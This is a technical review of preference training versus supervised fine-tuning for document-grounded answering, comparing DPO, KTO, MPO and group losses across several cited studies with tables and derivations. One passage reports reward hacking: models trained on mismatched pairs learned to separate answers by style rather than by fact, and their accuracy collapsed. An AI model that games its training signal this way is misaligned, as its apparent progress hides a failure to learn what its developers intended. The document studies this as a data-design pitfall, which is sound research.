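Preference data is slightly cheaper than reference answers. Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 for each reference answer from GPT-4o and $0.0011 for each preference judgement. For human labour, they cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a reference answer and $0.67 for a judgement. They found it worth spending a large share of the budget on SFT only when the budget was small or reference answers were much cheaper than judgements. With retrieved documents, the prices may be closer together, because a person has to read the chunks for either task. Once the person has found the 1932 chunk, writing down the date takes a few seconds. But writing a paragraph that draws on several chunks would still take much longer than choosing between two such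 paragraphs.

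## Do the rejected answers themselves teach anything?

Replacing one reference answer with many preference pairs changes the loss, gives the model more distinct good answers to train on, and adds bad ones. The developer usually also picks different settings, such as the learning rate. Any of these changes could explain why DPO beat SFT in Ext2Gen and FeedSum. If the bad answers contributed little, a developer could do as well by training the model to imitate several good answers per question, which is simpler.

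### Training settings in Ext2Gen and FeedSum

SFT repeated its examples far more often than DPO did in both experiments, because it had fewer of them.

| | Ext2Gen, SFT | Ext2Gen, DPO | FeedSum, SFT | FeedSum, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 18,000 references | 150,000 pairs | 14,000 references | 92,000 pairs |
| Steps, with 32 examples each | 9,000 | 9,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Passes through the data | 16 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 2.1 |
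| Learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.000005 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |

Sixteen passes is far more than the one or two that Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tried when they tuned SFT in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. With so much repetition, a model may memorise its references instead of learning to find answers in a noisy context. The learning rate could have made this worse. In Ext2Gen the SFT rate was 100 times the DPO rate, compared with twice in FeedSum. SFT usually needs a higher rate, but Song and colleagues report only one setting for each method, so SFT may have been far from its best. Overtraining might also explain why SFT on near-ideal references made the larger Llama less accurate.

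These differences probably favoured DPO, as did FeedSum's extra DPO steps. But the SFT targets were probably better on average than DPO's chosen answers, which favoured SFT. The SFT targets were the best outputs in the pool, while a chosen answer only had to be good enough and better than the rejected one.

A smaller DPO run allows a fairer comparison with SFT. To study the effect of data size, Song and colleagues trained a FeedSum model with DPO on 13,000 pairs for 3,000 steps. That is just under one pair per document and about seven passes over the data, almost the same as for SFT. This model averaged 0.707 on faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, compared with 0.672 for SFT on the best summary and 0.735 for DPO on all the pairs. DPO kept more than half of its lead over SFT, even though it no longer had more good summaries to learn from.

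Repetition did not ruin DPO either. With only 5,000 FeedSum pairs, each used about 19 times, it still scored 0.702. In Ext2Gen, DPO on 30,000 pairs, each used nearly ten times, gave the larger Llama a judge score of 0.815, compared with 0.763 for SFT and 0.860 for the full DPO run. But repetition may hurt SFT more, because SFT keeps making large updates until the model can almost reproduce the reference word for word, whereas DPO's updates shrink much sooner.

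### More good answers without the bad ones

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Memory Alignment*, included the comparison missing from Ext2Gen and FeedSum, which is SFT on all the good answers. However, they used factual questions that models answer from memory. They sampled eight answers per question from the model they were training, and a language model marked each one right or wrong against a standard answer. The results below are for Baichuan1-Chat, from the Chinese company Baichuan. The last column averages six tests, including the factual questions.

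| Further training | Accuracy on factual questions | Change in the six-test average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | – |
| SFT on one correct answer per question | 51.3 | +1.3 |
| SFT on all correct answers | 52.4 | +0.3 |
| DPO, 24,000 questions | 57.4 | +3.9 |
| DPO, all 178,000 questions | 58.3 | +5.0 |

Additional correct answers raised accuracy by one point but lowered the overall average. DPO did better than either kind of SFT even when trained on about a seventh of the questions. The chosen answers came from the same pool as the SFT targets, so the wrong answers are the most likely source of DPO's advantage.

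Imitation could teach the model little here, however, because it could already produce every answer it was imitating. When Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4's standard answers as SFT references instead, accuracy rose to 55.9, achieving about three quarters of the full DPO gain. But this training also damaged other abilities, lowering the six-test average by 10.2 points. They attribute the drop to GPT-4's terse answers being so unlike the model's own.

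### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

If rejected answers teach something, DPO should help even when the chosen answers are not worth imitating. Geng and colleagues tested this with UltraFeedback, the chat dataset. They removed all answers from models rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. The best remaining model, Vicuna-33B, ranked below both Llama models they then trained. They trained one copy of each Llama with DPO on the remaining pairs and another with SFT on the chosen answers from the same pairs. The scores are averages over eight tests of knowledge, maths, coding and other skills.

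| Further training | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| SFT on the weak chosen answers | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the weak pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

The two methods received roughly equal tuning, with six combinations of settings for SFT and eight for DPO. The 8-billion-parameter model lost 7.8 points when SFT trained it to imitate the weak answers, and gained 0.6 when DPO trained it to prefer them to weaker ones. Most of the difference between the methods is damage from SFT, which is unsurprising when the references are poor. Only the small gain from DPO supports the idea that the model learns from contrast.

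A toy experiment in which an answer's "quality" was just its number of bold headings shows the effect more clearly. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 headings per answer before training and 4.4 after SFT on answers with three. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it had learned to write more headings rather than to write three, and it wrote 81.1 per answer, turning nearly every word into a heading. DPO on the reversed pairs brought the number down to 1.1, and DPO on pairs with three headings on both sides left it at 6.1, almost the same as before training.

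DPO's formula allows this kind of extrapolation, but the model can go too far. If a developer always prefers the shorter of two correct answers, the model might leave out information users need.

Geng and colleagues also used DPO to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama to prefer its own answers to those of the 3-billion-parameter Llama, which raised its average from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the preferences reversed lowered it to 63.2. The differences are small, but the drop in the reversed run makes it unlikely that DPO would help whatever the pairs contained.

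The gains were larger for Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had gone through SFT but not preference training. The chosen answers came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and the rejected ones from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with no judge. Training on these pairs raised the Tülu model's average over 11 tests from 57.2 to 63.4. Tülu 3's original preference data, which used answers from much larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements, gave 63.0. Pairing answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with worse ones from a 0.5-billion-parameter model still raised the Tülu model's average by 2.1 points, although the 1.5-billion-parameter model itself scored 11.4 points below the Tülu model.

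The 3-billion-parameter Qwen is weak on average, but not on every test. It solved 63.1% of the problems in a hard maths test, compared with 31.2% for the Tülu model, so imitation could explain the Tülu model's improvement to 42.6%. Imitation can't easily explain the result on instruction following, where the Tülu model went from 71.3 to 78.6 although Qwen scored only 64.0. On DROP, a reading test with questions about a supplied paragraph, the Tülu model's score barely moved, from 61.2 to 62.0. Because DROP is the test most like answering from documents, the experiment is better evidence about contrast in general than about evidence-grounded answers.

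### Why two poor teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove that contrast can work in a much simpler setting, where each model is a vector $\theta$ that labels an input $x$ as 1 or 0 depending on the sign of their inner product. A vector $\theta^*$ labels everything correctly, and a model is more accurate the smaller its angle to $\theta^*$. Two teachers, $\theta_c$ and the less accurate $\theta_r$, label each input. The student raises the log-probability of the better teacher's label and lowers that of the worse teacher's. For normally distributed inputs, the average training step is in the direction

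$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert}-\frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

The better teacher has the larger component along $\theta^*$, so the difference between the two teachers has a positive component along it, however poor both are. Errors that the teachers share cancel. The remaining errors are noise, but in a space with many dimensions they rarely line up with the student's own errors. If the student is 80% accurate, the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, and there are more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers can improve the student, as long as training stops before the noise builds up.

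The proof assumes that the teachers' errors are random apart from their overall accuracy, which is doubtful for noisy contexts because a misleading chunk tends to lead many models to the same wrong answer. If both answers about the harbour bridge give 1923, the pair cannot teach the model to prefer 1932, even if one answer is better written.

Real pairs also have limits that the proof does not cover. Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets by pairing Qwen models of seven sizes. Widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers helped until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, but further widening made little difference. The Tülu model got worse when trained on answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model paired with answers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one. The log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers fell during this training. Geng and colleagues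 suspect that the model was unlearning good behaviour, because even the rejected answers were much better than its own.

Geng and colleagues also found that improving the chosen answers helped little once those answers were about as good as the trained model's own. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found that the quality of the chosen answers mattered most. Different tests may explain part of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues saw their largest effects on judged chat replies, while Geng and colleagues averaged results over 11 tests, most of which have checkable answers.

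### The same chosen answers on tasks with documents

Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) come closest to a matched comparison with supplied documents in *TrueBrief*. They trained Qwen2.5 models to summarise documents, using existing reference summaries as the chosen answers. A language model made the rejected answers by replacing names and other facts in each reference with false ones, then rewriting some of the sentences and adding unsupported information. The SFT models presumably imitated the same reference summaries. The table gives their faithfulness scores.

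| Parameters | No further training | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

DPO was ahead only for the two smallest models. Lakara and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation matters less as models grow. But the largest model scored 0.95 before any training, so neither method had much room to improve it. A harder test might again show a difference between the two methods.

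They also varied the rejected summaries for the smallest model. With false facts alone, faithfulness after DPO was 0.71, slightly worse than with no training. When they also rewrote one sentence, it rose to 0.77. When they rewrote at least half of the summary instead, it fell back to 0.71. If these differences are not noise, the choice of rejected answers determined whether DPO beat SFT or lost to it.

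Results on other document tasks are mixed. *RAC* (2026) trained models to ask clarifying questions based on retrieved passages. GPT-4 judged the DPO model more faithful more often than it did the SFT model, sometimes by more than two to one, but called many comparisons ties. In *OptiSet* (2026), where one model selects passages for another to answer from, training the selector with DPO led to more accurate answers than SFT, but the selector chose more passages. In *RPO* (2025), when every retrieved passage was wrong, a Llama 2 model answered 19.5% of questions correctly after SFT and 19.3% after DPO.

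Running DPO after SFT means more training, which could improve a model on its own. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) tests for this, but on logic problems that a program can verify, not questions about documents. For its 4-billion-parameter model, continued SFT scored higher than DPO on all four reported measures, by 0.001 to 0.030. DPO was more useful for a 27-billion-parameter model, where it raised the rate of verified correct results by 0.046 over SFT, but the published comparison with continued SFT is for the smaller model.

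### Whose mistakes the model trains on

Lowering the probability of a mistake is only useful if the model would otherwise make it. Suppose DPO makes the wrong answer "1923" ten times less likely. A fall from 0.6 to 0.06 makes the model's most common error much rarer, while users would not notice a fall from 0.0006 to 0.00006. Both changes lower the log-probability by 2.3, so they improve the DPO margin equally. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes the related argument that the shape of the logarithm amplifies the effect of the rejected answer until it can dominate training. Mistakes taken from other models are more likely to be ones the trained model would rarely make, so some of the training may be wasted on them.

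Zhang and colleagues compared sources of preference pairs for training Qwen2-7B-Instruct with DPO. Using the model's own answers raised its average on six tests by 2.2 points, while using Baichuan's answers raised it by 0.5. Right and wrong answers written by GPT-4 lowered it by 0.7. On the factual questions alone, Baichuan's answers worked almost as well as the model's own (58.2% and 58.8%), so the advantage of the model's own answers was mainly on other tasks. Both the chosen and the rejected answers changed with the source, so the comparison does not show how much the model's own mistakes contributed.

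Taking the chosen and rejected answers from different sources gave much worse results. When Baichuan1-Chat trained on pairs of GPT-4's correct answers and its own wrong ones, its accuracy fell from 48.2% to 5.4%. Even when the model wrote the chosen answers itself, with the relevant encyclopedia text in the prompt, its accuracy fell to 18.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to lower its loss. Here the model could tell the two answers apart by their style without learning which facts were right.

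A developer could make preference pairs for RAG in an obvious way, by having the model answer once with only the 1932 chunk and once with all ten chunks, then labelling the first answer as chosen. If the chosen answers are also shorter or more direct, DPO may teach the model brevity instead of how to handle the 1923 chunk. Ext2Gen mostly avoids this problem because the same eight models wrote both chosen and rejected answers. Knowing which model wrote an answer still gives some clue to its label, since the largest Llama wrote 16.9% of the chosen answers and 5.6% of the rejected ones, while the smallest wrote 7.9% of the chosen and 22.7% of the rejected.

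Answers borrowed from another model can also be too good to use as rejected examples. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) used answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the rejected ones when they missed at least one of the prompt's requirements. DPO on these pairs did worse than SFT. One suggested reason is that a rejected answer may still meet some of the requirements, so DPO also discourages the parts that were right. A RAG answer with three supported statements and one false one could cause the same problem.

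However, a model can also learn from other models' mistakes. Llama 3 8B was not among the 13 models that wrote FeedSum's summaries, so all of its rejected summaries came from other models, and DPO still improved it considerably. The same is true of the Tülu model that trained on Qwen's answers. Other models' mistakes probably work when the models share weaknesses, as they would if several small models confused the two bridges. A model's own mistakes are the safer choice, provided that the chosen answers are similar in style, but little evidence shows how much they add when the model works from documents.

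### An experiment that would settle the question

The Ext2Gen data could be used to test this directly, because Song and colleagues already have 192,000 scored answers. One model would be trained with SFT on every chosen answer, weighted by the number of pairs it appears in. A second would be trained with the same SFT loss plus the DPO loss on those pairs, as in the combined loss that Pang and colleagues used for maths. Both runs would use the same questions and chosen answers, but only the second would use the rejected answers.

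Plain DPO can shift probability to answers outside the pair, which could hide anything useful that the rejected answers taught. Keeping the SFT term in both runs prevents this shift. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) gives an extreme example of the problem, in which the DPO loss is zero even though the chosen answer has a probability of only 0.2, the rejected answer 0 and a third answer 0.8.

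The DPO loss also compares the trained model with the starting model, which might help by itself. A control run could keep that loss but pair each chosen answer with another of equal quality, as Geng and colleagues did with their three-heading answers. If this control did no better than SFT, any gain from the original pairs would come from the difference in quality between their answers. Another run could replace the borrowed rejected answers with the trained model's own errors, matched to the chosen answers in length and format so that style does not reveal which answer was rejected.

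Each of the four runs would need the same amount of tuning, for example by trying eight combinations of learning rate and number of passes and picking the best on separate questions. A judge that had no part in selecting the training answers should do the final grading. With 1,000 test questions and scores near 0.8, a gap of up to about 0.035 could easily be chance, so 4,000 questions would be better. Geng and colleagues needed 4 to 6 hours on one H100 server to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 100,000 pairs. At that speed, 32 runs with 150,000 pairs each would take about 200 to 300 server-hours, and Ext2Gen's long prompts would add to that.

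In Ext2Gen, DPO's lead over SFT shrank from 97 correct answers per 1,000 to 52 when DPO had 30,000 pairs instead of 150,000. Tuning SFT better and training it on all the good answers would probably narrow the lead further, but it is unlikely to disappear, given the results of Zhang and colleagues.

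## Does more feedback per question help?

A developer who has collected and scored eight answers to the bridge question can form one or many preference pairs from them. The extra pairs take little work to make, and Ext2Gen and FeedSum both used more than six per question. How much they help depends on how much information they add to the first pair.

### Counting pairs

Eight answers give at most $8 \times 7/2 = 28$ pairs. If the judge only marks answers right or wrong, two answers with the same mark have no winner, so only pairs of one right and one wrong answer are usable. Five right and three wrong answers give $5 \times 3 = 15$ such pairs, seven right and one wrong give seven, and eight wrong give none.

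The 15 pairs come from only eight verdicts, with five answers marked right and three marked wrong, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. A right answer mistakenly marked wrong would be the rejected answer in five pairs, a third of the total, while a wrong answer mistakenly marked right would be the preferred answer in three.

The pairs also overlap in what they train. A DPO margin is the difference between two answers' scores, where a score is $\beta$ times the change in an answer's log-probability since the start. Eight scores have only seven independent differences, so seven well-chosen margins determine the other eight. At the start of training every pair has the same weight, and the average step over all 15 pairs is

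$$\frac{\beta}{2}\left[\frac{1}{5}\sum_{\text{right}}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{\text{wrong}}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Training on every pair of right and wrong answers to a question amounts to one comparison between the average right answer and the average wrong one. A single pair picked at random gives the same training step on average, but with more noise. Extra pairs should therefore help by reducing that noise and showing the model more distinct answers. Both benefits should shrink as the number of answers grows.

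### Larger training sets in Ext2Gen and FeedSum

Song and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama separately on Ext2Gen and FeedSum sets of different sizes. The Ext2Gen scores average the four answer measures, and the FeedSum scores average faithfulness, completeness and conciseness.

| Ext2Gen pairs | Average score | FeedSum pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.536 | 0 | 0.632 |
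| 30,000 | 0.620 | 13,000 | 0.707 |
| 60,000 | 0.629 | 23,000 | 0.717 |
| 90,000 | 0.625 | 46,000 | 0.730 |
| 120,000 | 0.637 | 92,000 | 0.735 |
| 150,000 | 0.644 | – | – |

In Ext2Gen, the first 30,000 pairs gave 78% of the total gain, and in FeedSum, the first 13,000 gave 73%. The dip at 90,000 pairs is small enough to be noise. In FeedSum, faithfulness stopped improving at 23,000 pairs, and most of the later gain was in conciseness. Song and colleagues suggest about 50,000 pairs as a reasonable number for summaries.

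Neither study is known to have varied the number of pairs per question while keeping the questions fixed, so neither isolates the effect. If the smaller sets were random samples and the pairs were spread evenly over the questions, 30,000 pairs would leave about one in six Ext2Gen questions without a pair, and 13,000 would leave out over a third of FeedSum's documents. The larger sets would then have added questions as well as pairs per question. Ext2Gen's smaller sets were also repeated more often, because every run had the same number of steps.

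### More answers to the same questions

*GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test, although it uses general prompts without documents. Sixteen models answered each prompt, and a reward model ranked the answers. The top eight counted as good and the bottom eight as bad, with no ranking inside either group. The researchers then trained models to prefer each good answer over each bad one, with an SFT term on the good answers. The results below are for a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model, averaged over 15 tests of maths, reasoning, coding and instruction following.

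| Good and bad answers per prompt | Pairs per prompt | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0 | 39.0 |
| 1 and 1, picked at random | 1 | 48.5 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 50.6 |
| 4 and 4 | 16 | 51.7 |
| 8 and 8 | 64 | 52.0 |

Training a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model on one random pair of answers per question raised its average score by 9.5 points, to 56.5. Using 16 pairs raised it to 59.6, and using 64 added only about 0.4 more. Leng and colleagues conclude that groups of answers consistently beat single pairs, but their smallest model, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, is an exception. It averaged 32.8 with one random pair and 31.8 with all pairs, and the best of three other group losses only matched the single pair.

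Leng and colleagues closed more than half of the gap with a single pair by matching the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. The 7-billion-parameter model then averaged 50.5 and the 32-billion-parameter model 58.4. A developer still has to generate and score all the answers to find that pair, but training on it takes much less computation than training on eight good and eight bad answers, which means processing eight times as many answers at each step. The researchers did not test whether using the extra computation on more prompts would have helped more.

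In the same experiments, SFT on all eight good answers gave the 7-billion-parameter model an average of only 42.7. Training on one random pair with the SFT term did much better, which is further evidence that the model learns from rejected answers. However, the learning rate for SFT was 0.000001, far below the usual rate, so a better-tuned SFT run might have scored higher.

In the experiment most like the bridge case, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on its own answers to maths problems. It answered each problem eight times, and a program marked the answers right or wrong. Maths accuracy averaged 45.7 with one random pair per problem, 46.6 with all pairs and 47.6 with the best group losses, so using more of the answers added about one or two points.

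### Comparing whole sets of answers

A loss can also treat the good answers as one set and the bad answers as another. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, call their version MPO. Each answer gets a weight $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the change in its log-probability since the start. If someone drew one answer from the whole pool with probabilities in proportion to these weights, the chance of drawing a chosen one would be

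$$P = \frac{\sum_{y \in \text{chosen}} e^{\beta r(y)}}{\sum_{y \in \text{chosen}} e^{\beta r(y)} + \sum_{y \in \text{rejected}} e^{\beta r(y)}}$$

and the loss is $-\log P$. With one chosen and one rejected answer, this is exactly the DPO loss.

Suppose the bridge question has two chosen and two rejected answers, and $\beta$ is 1. At the start all four weights are 1, so $P$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The table below shows the changes in log-probability after some training. The weights are now 2.72, 1, 0.37 and 1, which gives $P = 3.72/5.09 = 0.73$ and a loss of 0.31. The last two columns show how strongly the next step raises or lowers each answer's log-probability, first under MPO and then under the average DPO loss over all four pairs.

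| Answer | Label | Change so far | MPO | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932. | Chosen | +1 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| It opened in 1932. | Chosen | 0 | +0.07 | +0.19 |
| The bridge opened in 1923. | Rejected | -1 | -0.07 | -0.10 |
| The bridge opened in 1930. | Rejected | 0 | -0.20 | -0.19 |

Both losses act most strongly on the wrong answer that has not yet become less likely. Among the right answers, the all-pairs loss mostly raises the one that has fallen behind, while MPO mostly raises the one that has already become more likely, because its loss depends only on the total weight of the chosen set. MPO's behaviour is harmless when any correct wording will do, as with a date, but it could be a drawback if the answer that falls behind is the more complete one.

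The difference had little effect in tests by Leng and colleagues, where the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.7 with MPO and 52.0 with all pairs. Gupta and colleagues report a larger gain of up to about 17.5% in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 over the strongest earlier method. They also prove that a measure of bias in the trained model shrinks with the square root of the number of answers per question, so halving it would take four times as many answers. This fits the diminishing returns in the Olmo results.

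A weighted version of MPO also uses the answers' scores. It puts every answer that scores above the question's average in the chosen set and the rest in the rejected set, then gives extra weight to answers far from the average. This is risky for questions with one correct date. If all eight answers correctly give 1932 and their scores differ only because of wording, the method would still put some of them in the rejected set.

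Group losses can also need a lot of memory, because each answer's training step depends on the scores of all the others. Processing 64 pairs one at a time avoids this, but it means running the model on 128 answers instead of 16. Leng and colleagues first compute all 16 log-probabilities without storing the intermediate results that training needs. They use these to work out the step strengths, like those in the last two columns of the table, then train on the answers one at a time, weighting each by its strength. The resulting step is the same as training on all 16 together, and memory use hardly grows with the number of answers.

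### When group losses fail

Group losses needed the SFT term. Leng and colleagues repeated the 7-billion-parameter runs without it, at a $\beta$ of 2. The model averaged 39.0 before training. By the end, it averaged 45.6 with one pair per prompt, but only 11.3 with all pairs and 4.5 with MPO. A likely reason is that more rejected answers mean more training steps that push probabilities down, with nothing to keep the good answers probable. However, Ext2Gen's DPO models did not collapse with about eight pairs per question. Those runs updated only a small set of added parameters, which may have limited the damage.

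Details of the loss can matter more than the number of answers. *MPPO* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback, which has four GPT-4-scored answers per prompt. Its losses need no starting model and use the typical probability per token, $p$, which is the exponential of SimPO's average log-probability. The table gives results on Arena-Hard and on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn tasks that a language model grades from 1 to 10.

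| Training | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 4.62 | 3.3 |
| DPO | 5.93 | 15.9 |
| SimPO | 5.97 | 23.4 |
| Best answer against one random other | 5.96 | 19.1 |
| Best answer against three others, merged | 6.16 | 21.6 |
| Best answer against three others, separately | 5.84 | 5.1 |
| All six pairs, merged | 5.77 | 7.8 |
| All six pairs, separately | 5.72 | 14.6 |
| Full ranking of four answers | 5.87 | 5.4 |

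Only one of the five losses that use all four answers beat the single pair. Its lead on Arena-Hard was 2.5 points over 500 prompts, which could be chance. The gap between the merged and separate versions is harder to explain. With $p_w$ for the best answer and $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ for the others, the two losses are

$$-\log \sigma(3p_w - p_1 - p_2 - p_3) \quad\text{and}\quad -\sum_{i=1}^{3} \log \sigma(p_w - p_i)$$

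When the four probabilities are equal, the losses have the same gradient, and they diverge only slowly as the margins grow. Xie and colleagues describe the training curves as similar. Yet the first model won 21.6% of its Arena-Hard comparisons and the second won 5.1%. Such a large difference from such similar losses suggests that the results depend heavily on the learning rate or on chance, so they are weak evidence on whether more feedback per question helps.

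### Choosing one pair from many answers

Sampling more answers per question can help even if the developer keeps only one pair, but the usual rule of pairing the best answer with the worst works less well when the sample is large. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sampled up to 400 answers per UltraFeedback prompt from the model they were about to train. They scored the answers with a reward model, then ran DPO with the best answer as chosen and the worst as rejected. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 45.2 on AlpacaEval 2 with 5 answers per prompt and 46.9 with 20, but only 43.0 with 60 and 42.0 with 400.

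To find a better rule, they treated each prompt's scores as roughly normally distributed, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. They took seven answers per prompt, namely the best, the worst and those nearest to $\mu - 2\sigma$, $\mu - \sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu + \sigma$ and $\mu + 2\sigma$. These make 21 possible pairs. They trained a separate model on each for four starting models, or 84 models in all, with 200 answers per prompt. A smaller set of runs used 400 answers and gave these results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 23.8 before training:

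| Rejected answer | Best answer chosen | Answer near $\mu + 2\sigma$ chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| Near $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| Near $\mu - \sigma$ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| Near $\mu$ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| Near $\mu + \sigma$ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| Near $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 28.4 | – |

Xiao and colleagues emphasise $\mu - 2\sigma$ as the best score for the rejected answer, but when the best answer was the chosen one, rejected answers scoring anywhere from there up to the average worked about as well. Rejected answers at either extreme did worse. The model learned little from near-ties, shown in the bottom rows, and its training loss hardly fell when it had to separate two excellent answers.

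Using the worst of 400 answers as the rejected one causes a different problem. The expected gap between the best and worst of $n$ scores is roughly $2\sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$, so it grows with $n$. Xiao and colleagues argue that best-and-worst pairs are so easy to separate that the DPO loss flattens out and the model overfits to outliers. These pairs did have the lowest training loss but not the best results. The worst of 400 answers about the bridge might be garbled or off the subject, and since the model would almost never write such an answer, learning to reject it teaches the model nothing about 1923.

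Their practical rule is to reject the worst of five random answers and choose the best of all $n$. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for $\mu - 2\sigma$, but for a normal distribution it averages only about $1.2\sigma$ below the mean. The table suggests that this difference hardly matters. Under this rule, scores rose for three of the four models as $n$ grew from 5 to 200, while the score for the fourth, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fell slightly after 100.

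The gain was small for the amount of sampling. With 400 answers and the rejected answer at $\mu - 2\sigma$, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 49.1, about four points above the researchers' own result with five answers. But Meng and colleagues had already reported 48.2 for DPO with five answers on the same model, so using 80 times as many answers may have added less than one point.

These results do not contradict those of Leng and colleagues, who paired the best and worst of only 16 answers. For questions with one correct date, scores fall into two groups instead of a bell curve, so the equivalent rule would be to choose a well-supported right answer and reject a wrong one that the model often gives.

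### Pairs that teach something else

Extra pairs can shift training towards a different goal. Ext2Gen's second pairing rule added 30,000 pairs to the 120,000 from the first. The two answers in each added pair tied on inclusion and the judge's verdict, but their combined ROUGE-L and BERTScore differed by more than 0.30. This threshold excludes near-ties in wording, but the preference in the added pairs still isn't based on which answer is correct.

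| Pairs used for DPO, larger Llama | Inclusion | Judge | Average of four measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000, first rule | 0.481 | 0.889 | 0.610 |
| 120,000, second rule | 0.467 | 0.847 | 0.637 |
| 150,000, second rule | 0.463 | 0.860 | 0.644 |

With the number of pairs held at 120,000, the judge marked 42 more answers per 1,000 as correct under the first rule. That is more than the second rule gained by increasing the pairs from 60,000 to 150,000. The first rule's model also wrote longer answers, which gives it more chances to include the right one. Still, a developer who cares mainly about correctness would do better with the smaller set, although Song and colleagues prefer the larger one for its better average.

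In FeedSum, 5,000 pairs with detailed ratings did better than 92,000 pairs with cruder ratings. Human feedback on only about 1,000 summaries gave an average of 0.666, slightly above the best result with crude ratings. The crude ratings mostly separated newer models from older ones, so adding more of those pairs repeats the same information about which model wrote the text.

Any pool of many models carries some of this risk, including the pool Leng and colleagues used, whose models ranged from 0.6 to 120 billion parameters. Taking all the answers from the model being trained avoids the risk.

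### Keeping only answers that evaluators agree on

If wrong verdicts affect many pairs, it may be better to discard doubtful answers before pairing them. Suppose three judges are each right 90% of the time and err independently. All three are right on 73% of answers and all wrong on 0.1%, so keeping only unanimous verdicts cuts the error rate from 10% to about 0.14% and loses about a quarter of the data. Real judges share weaknesses, however, so if the 1923 chunk misleads all three, they will unanimously approve the wrong date.

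Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Better Alignment*, applied a strict filter of this type to single answers, then used those that passed for KTO instead of forming pairs. Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote four answers to each of 13,559 general prompts. Three copies of Qwen3-8B scored every answer from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factuality and one for conciseness, and a fourth subtracted up to 0.15 for flaws. An answer counted as good if all three scores were at least 7 and bad if all were at most 4, provided the scores' variance was below 2.5. Only 1,871 of the 54,236 answers passed, so at least six in seven prompts contributed no answers.

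| Training data for KTO | Answers | MT-Bench | Instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 7.41 | 52.7 |
| Standard UltraFeedback labels | 20,000 | 7.25 | 54.0 |
| Random answers from the pool | 1,871 | 7.10 | 52.8 |
| Helpfulness score only | 1,871 | 7.18 | 53.2 |
| All three scores, no variance check | 4,297 | 7.24 | 53.6 |
| Full filter | 1,871 | 7.50 | 57.3 |

The full filter gave the best results with less than a tenth of the standard data. On MT-Bench, its model scored only 0.09 above the untrained model, and every other KTO run made the model worse. The gain was clearer on IFEval (4.6 points), which uses a program to check whether the model followed instructions. GPT-4o also preferred the filtered model's answers to a SimPO model's, by 50.4% to 27.1% with the rest ties, but the SimPO model had scored below the untrained model on MT-Bench. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,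 the filter kept a similar share of answers and did not improve the MT-Bench score.

It is puzzling that the variance check removed more than half of the answers that had passed the score thresholds, because three scores between 7 and 10 cannot differ much. Their variance is at most 3 if the formula divides by two and at most 2 if it divides by three. In the second case, a limit of 2.5 would not remove any answers.

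The three evaluators also scored different qualities, and only one scored factuality. Their agreement therefore means that an answer was good or bad on all three qualities, not that three evaluators checked its facts. The conciseness score may also have harmed maths results on MT-Bench, which fell from 6.45 to 5.70. Yao and colleagues suggest that this evaluator penalised the long derivations that maths questions need.

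For evidence-grounded answers, a closer equivalent would be to have several different models check each answer against the chunks. But requiring a unanimous vote would tend to remove questions like the bridge one, where the 1923 chunk misleads only some of the models. A small model most needs practice on those questions, so a developer might send them to a person instead of discarding them.

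## Do DPO, KTO and SimPO give different results?

Ext2Gen's main results come from DPO, but Song and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama with KTO and SimPO. The table gives the judge's scores on the 1,000 test questions, rounded to two decimal places.

| Further training | Judge |
|---|---|
| None | 0.73 |
| SimPO | 0.74 |
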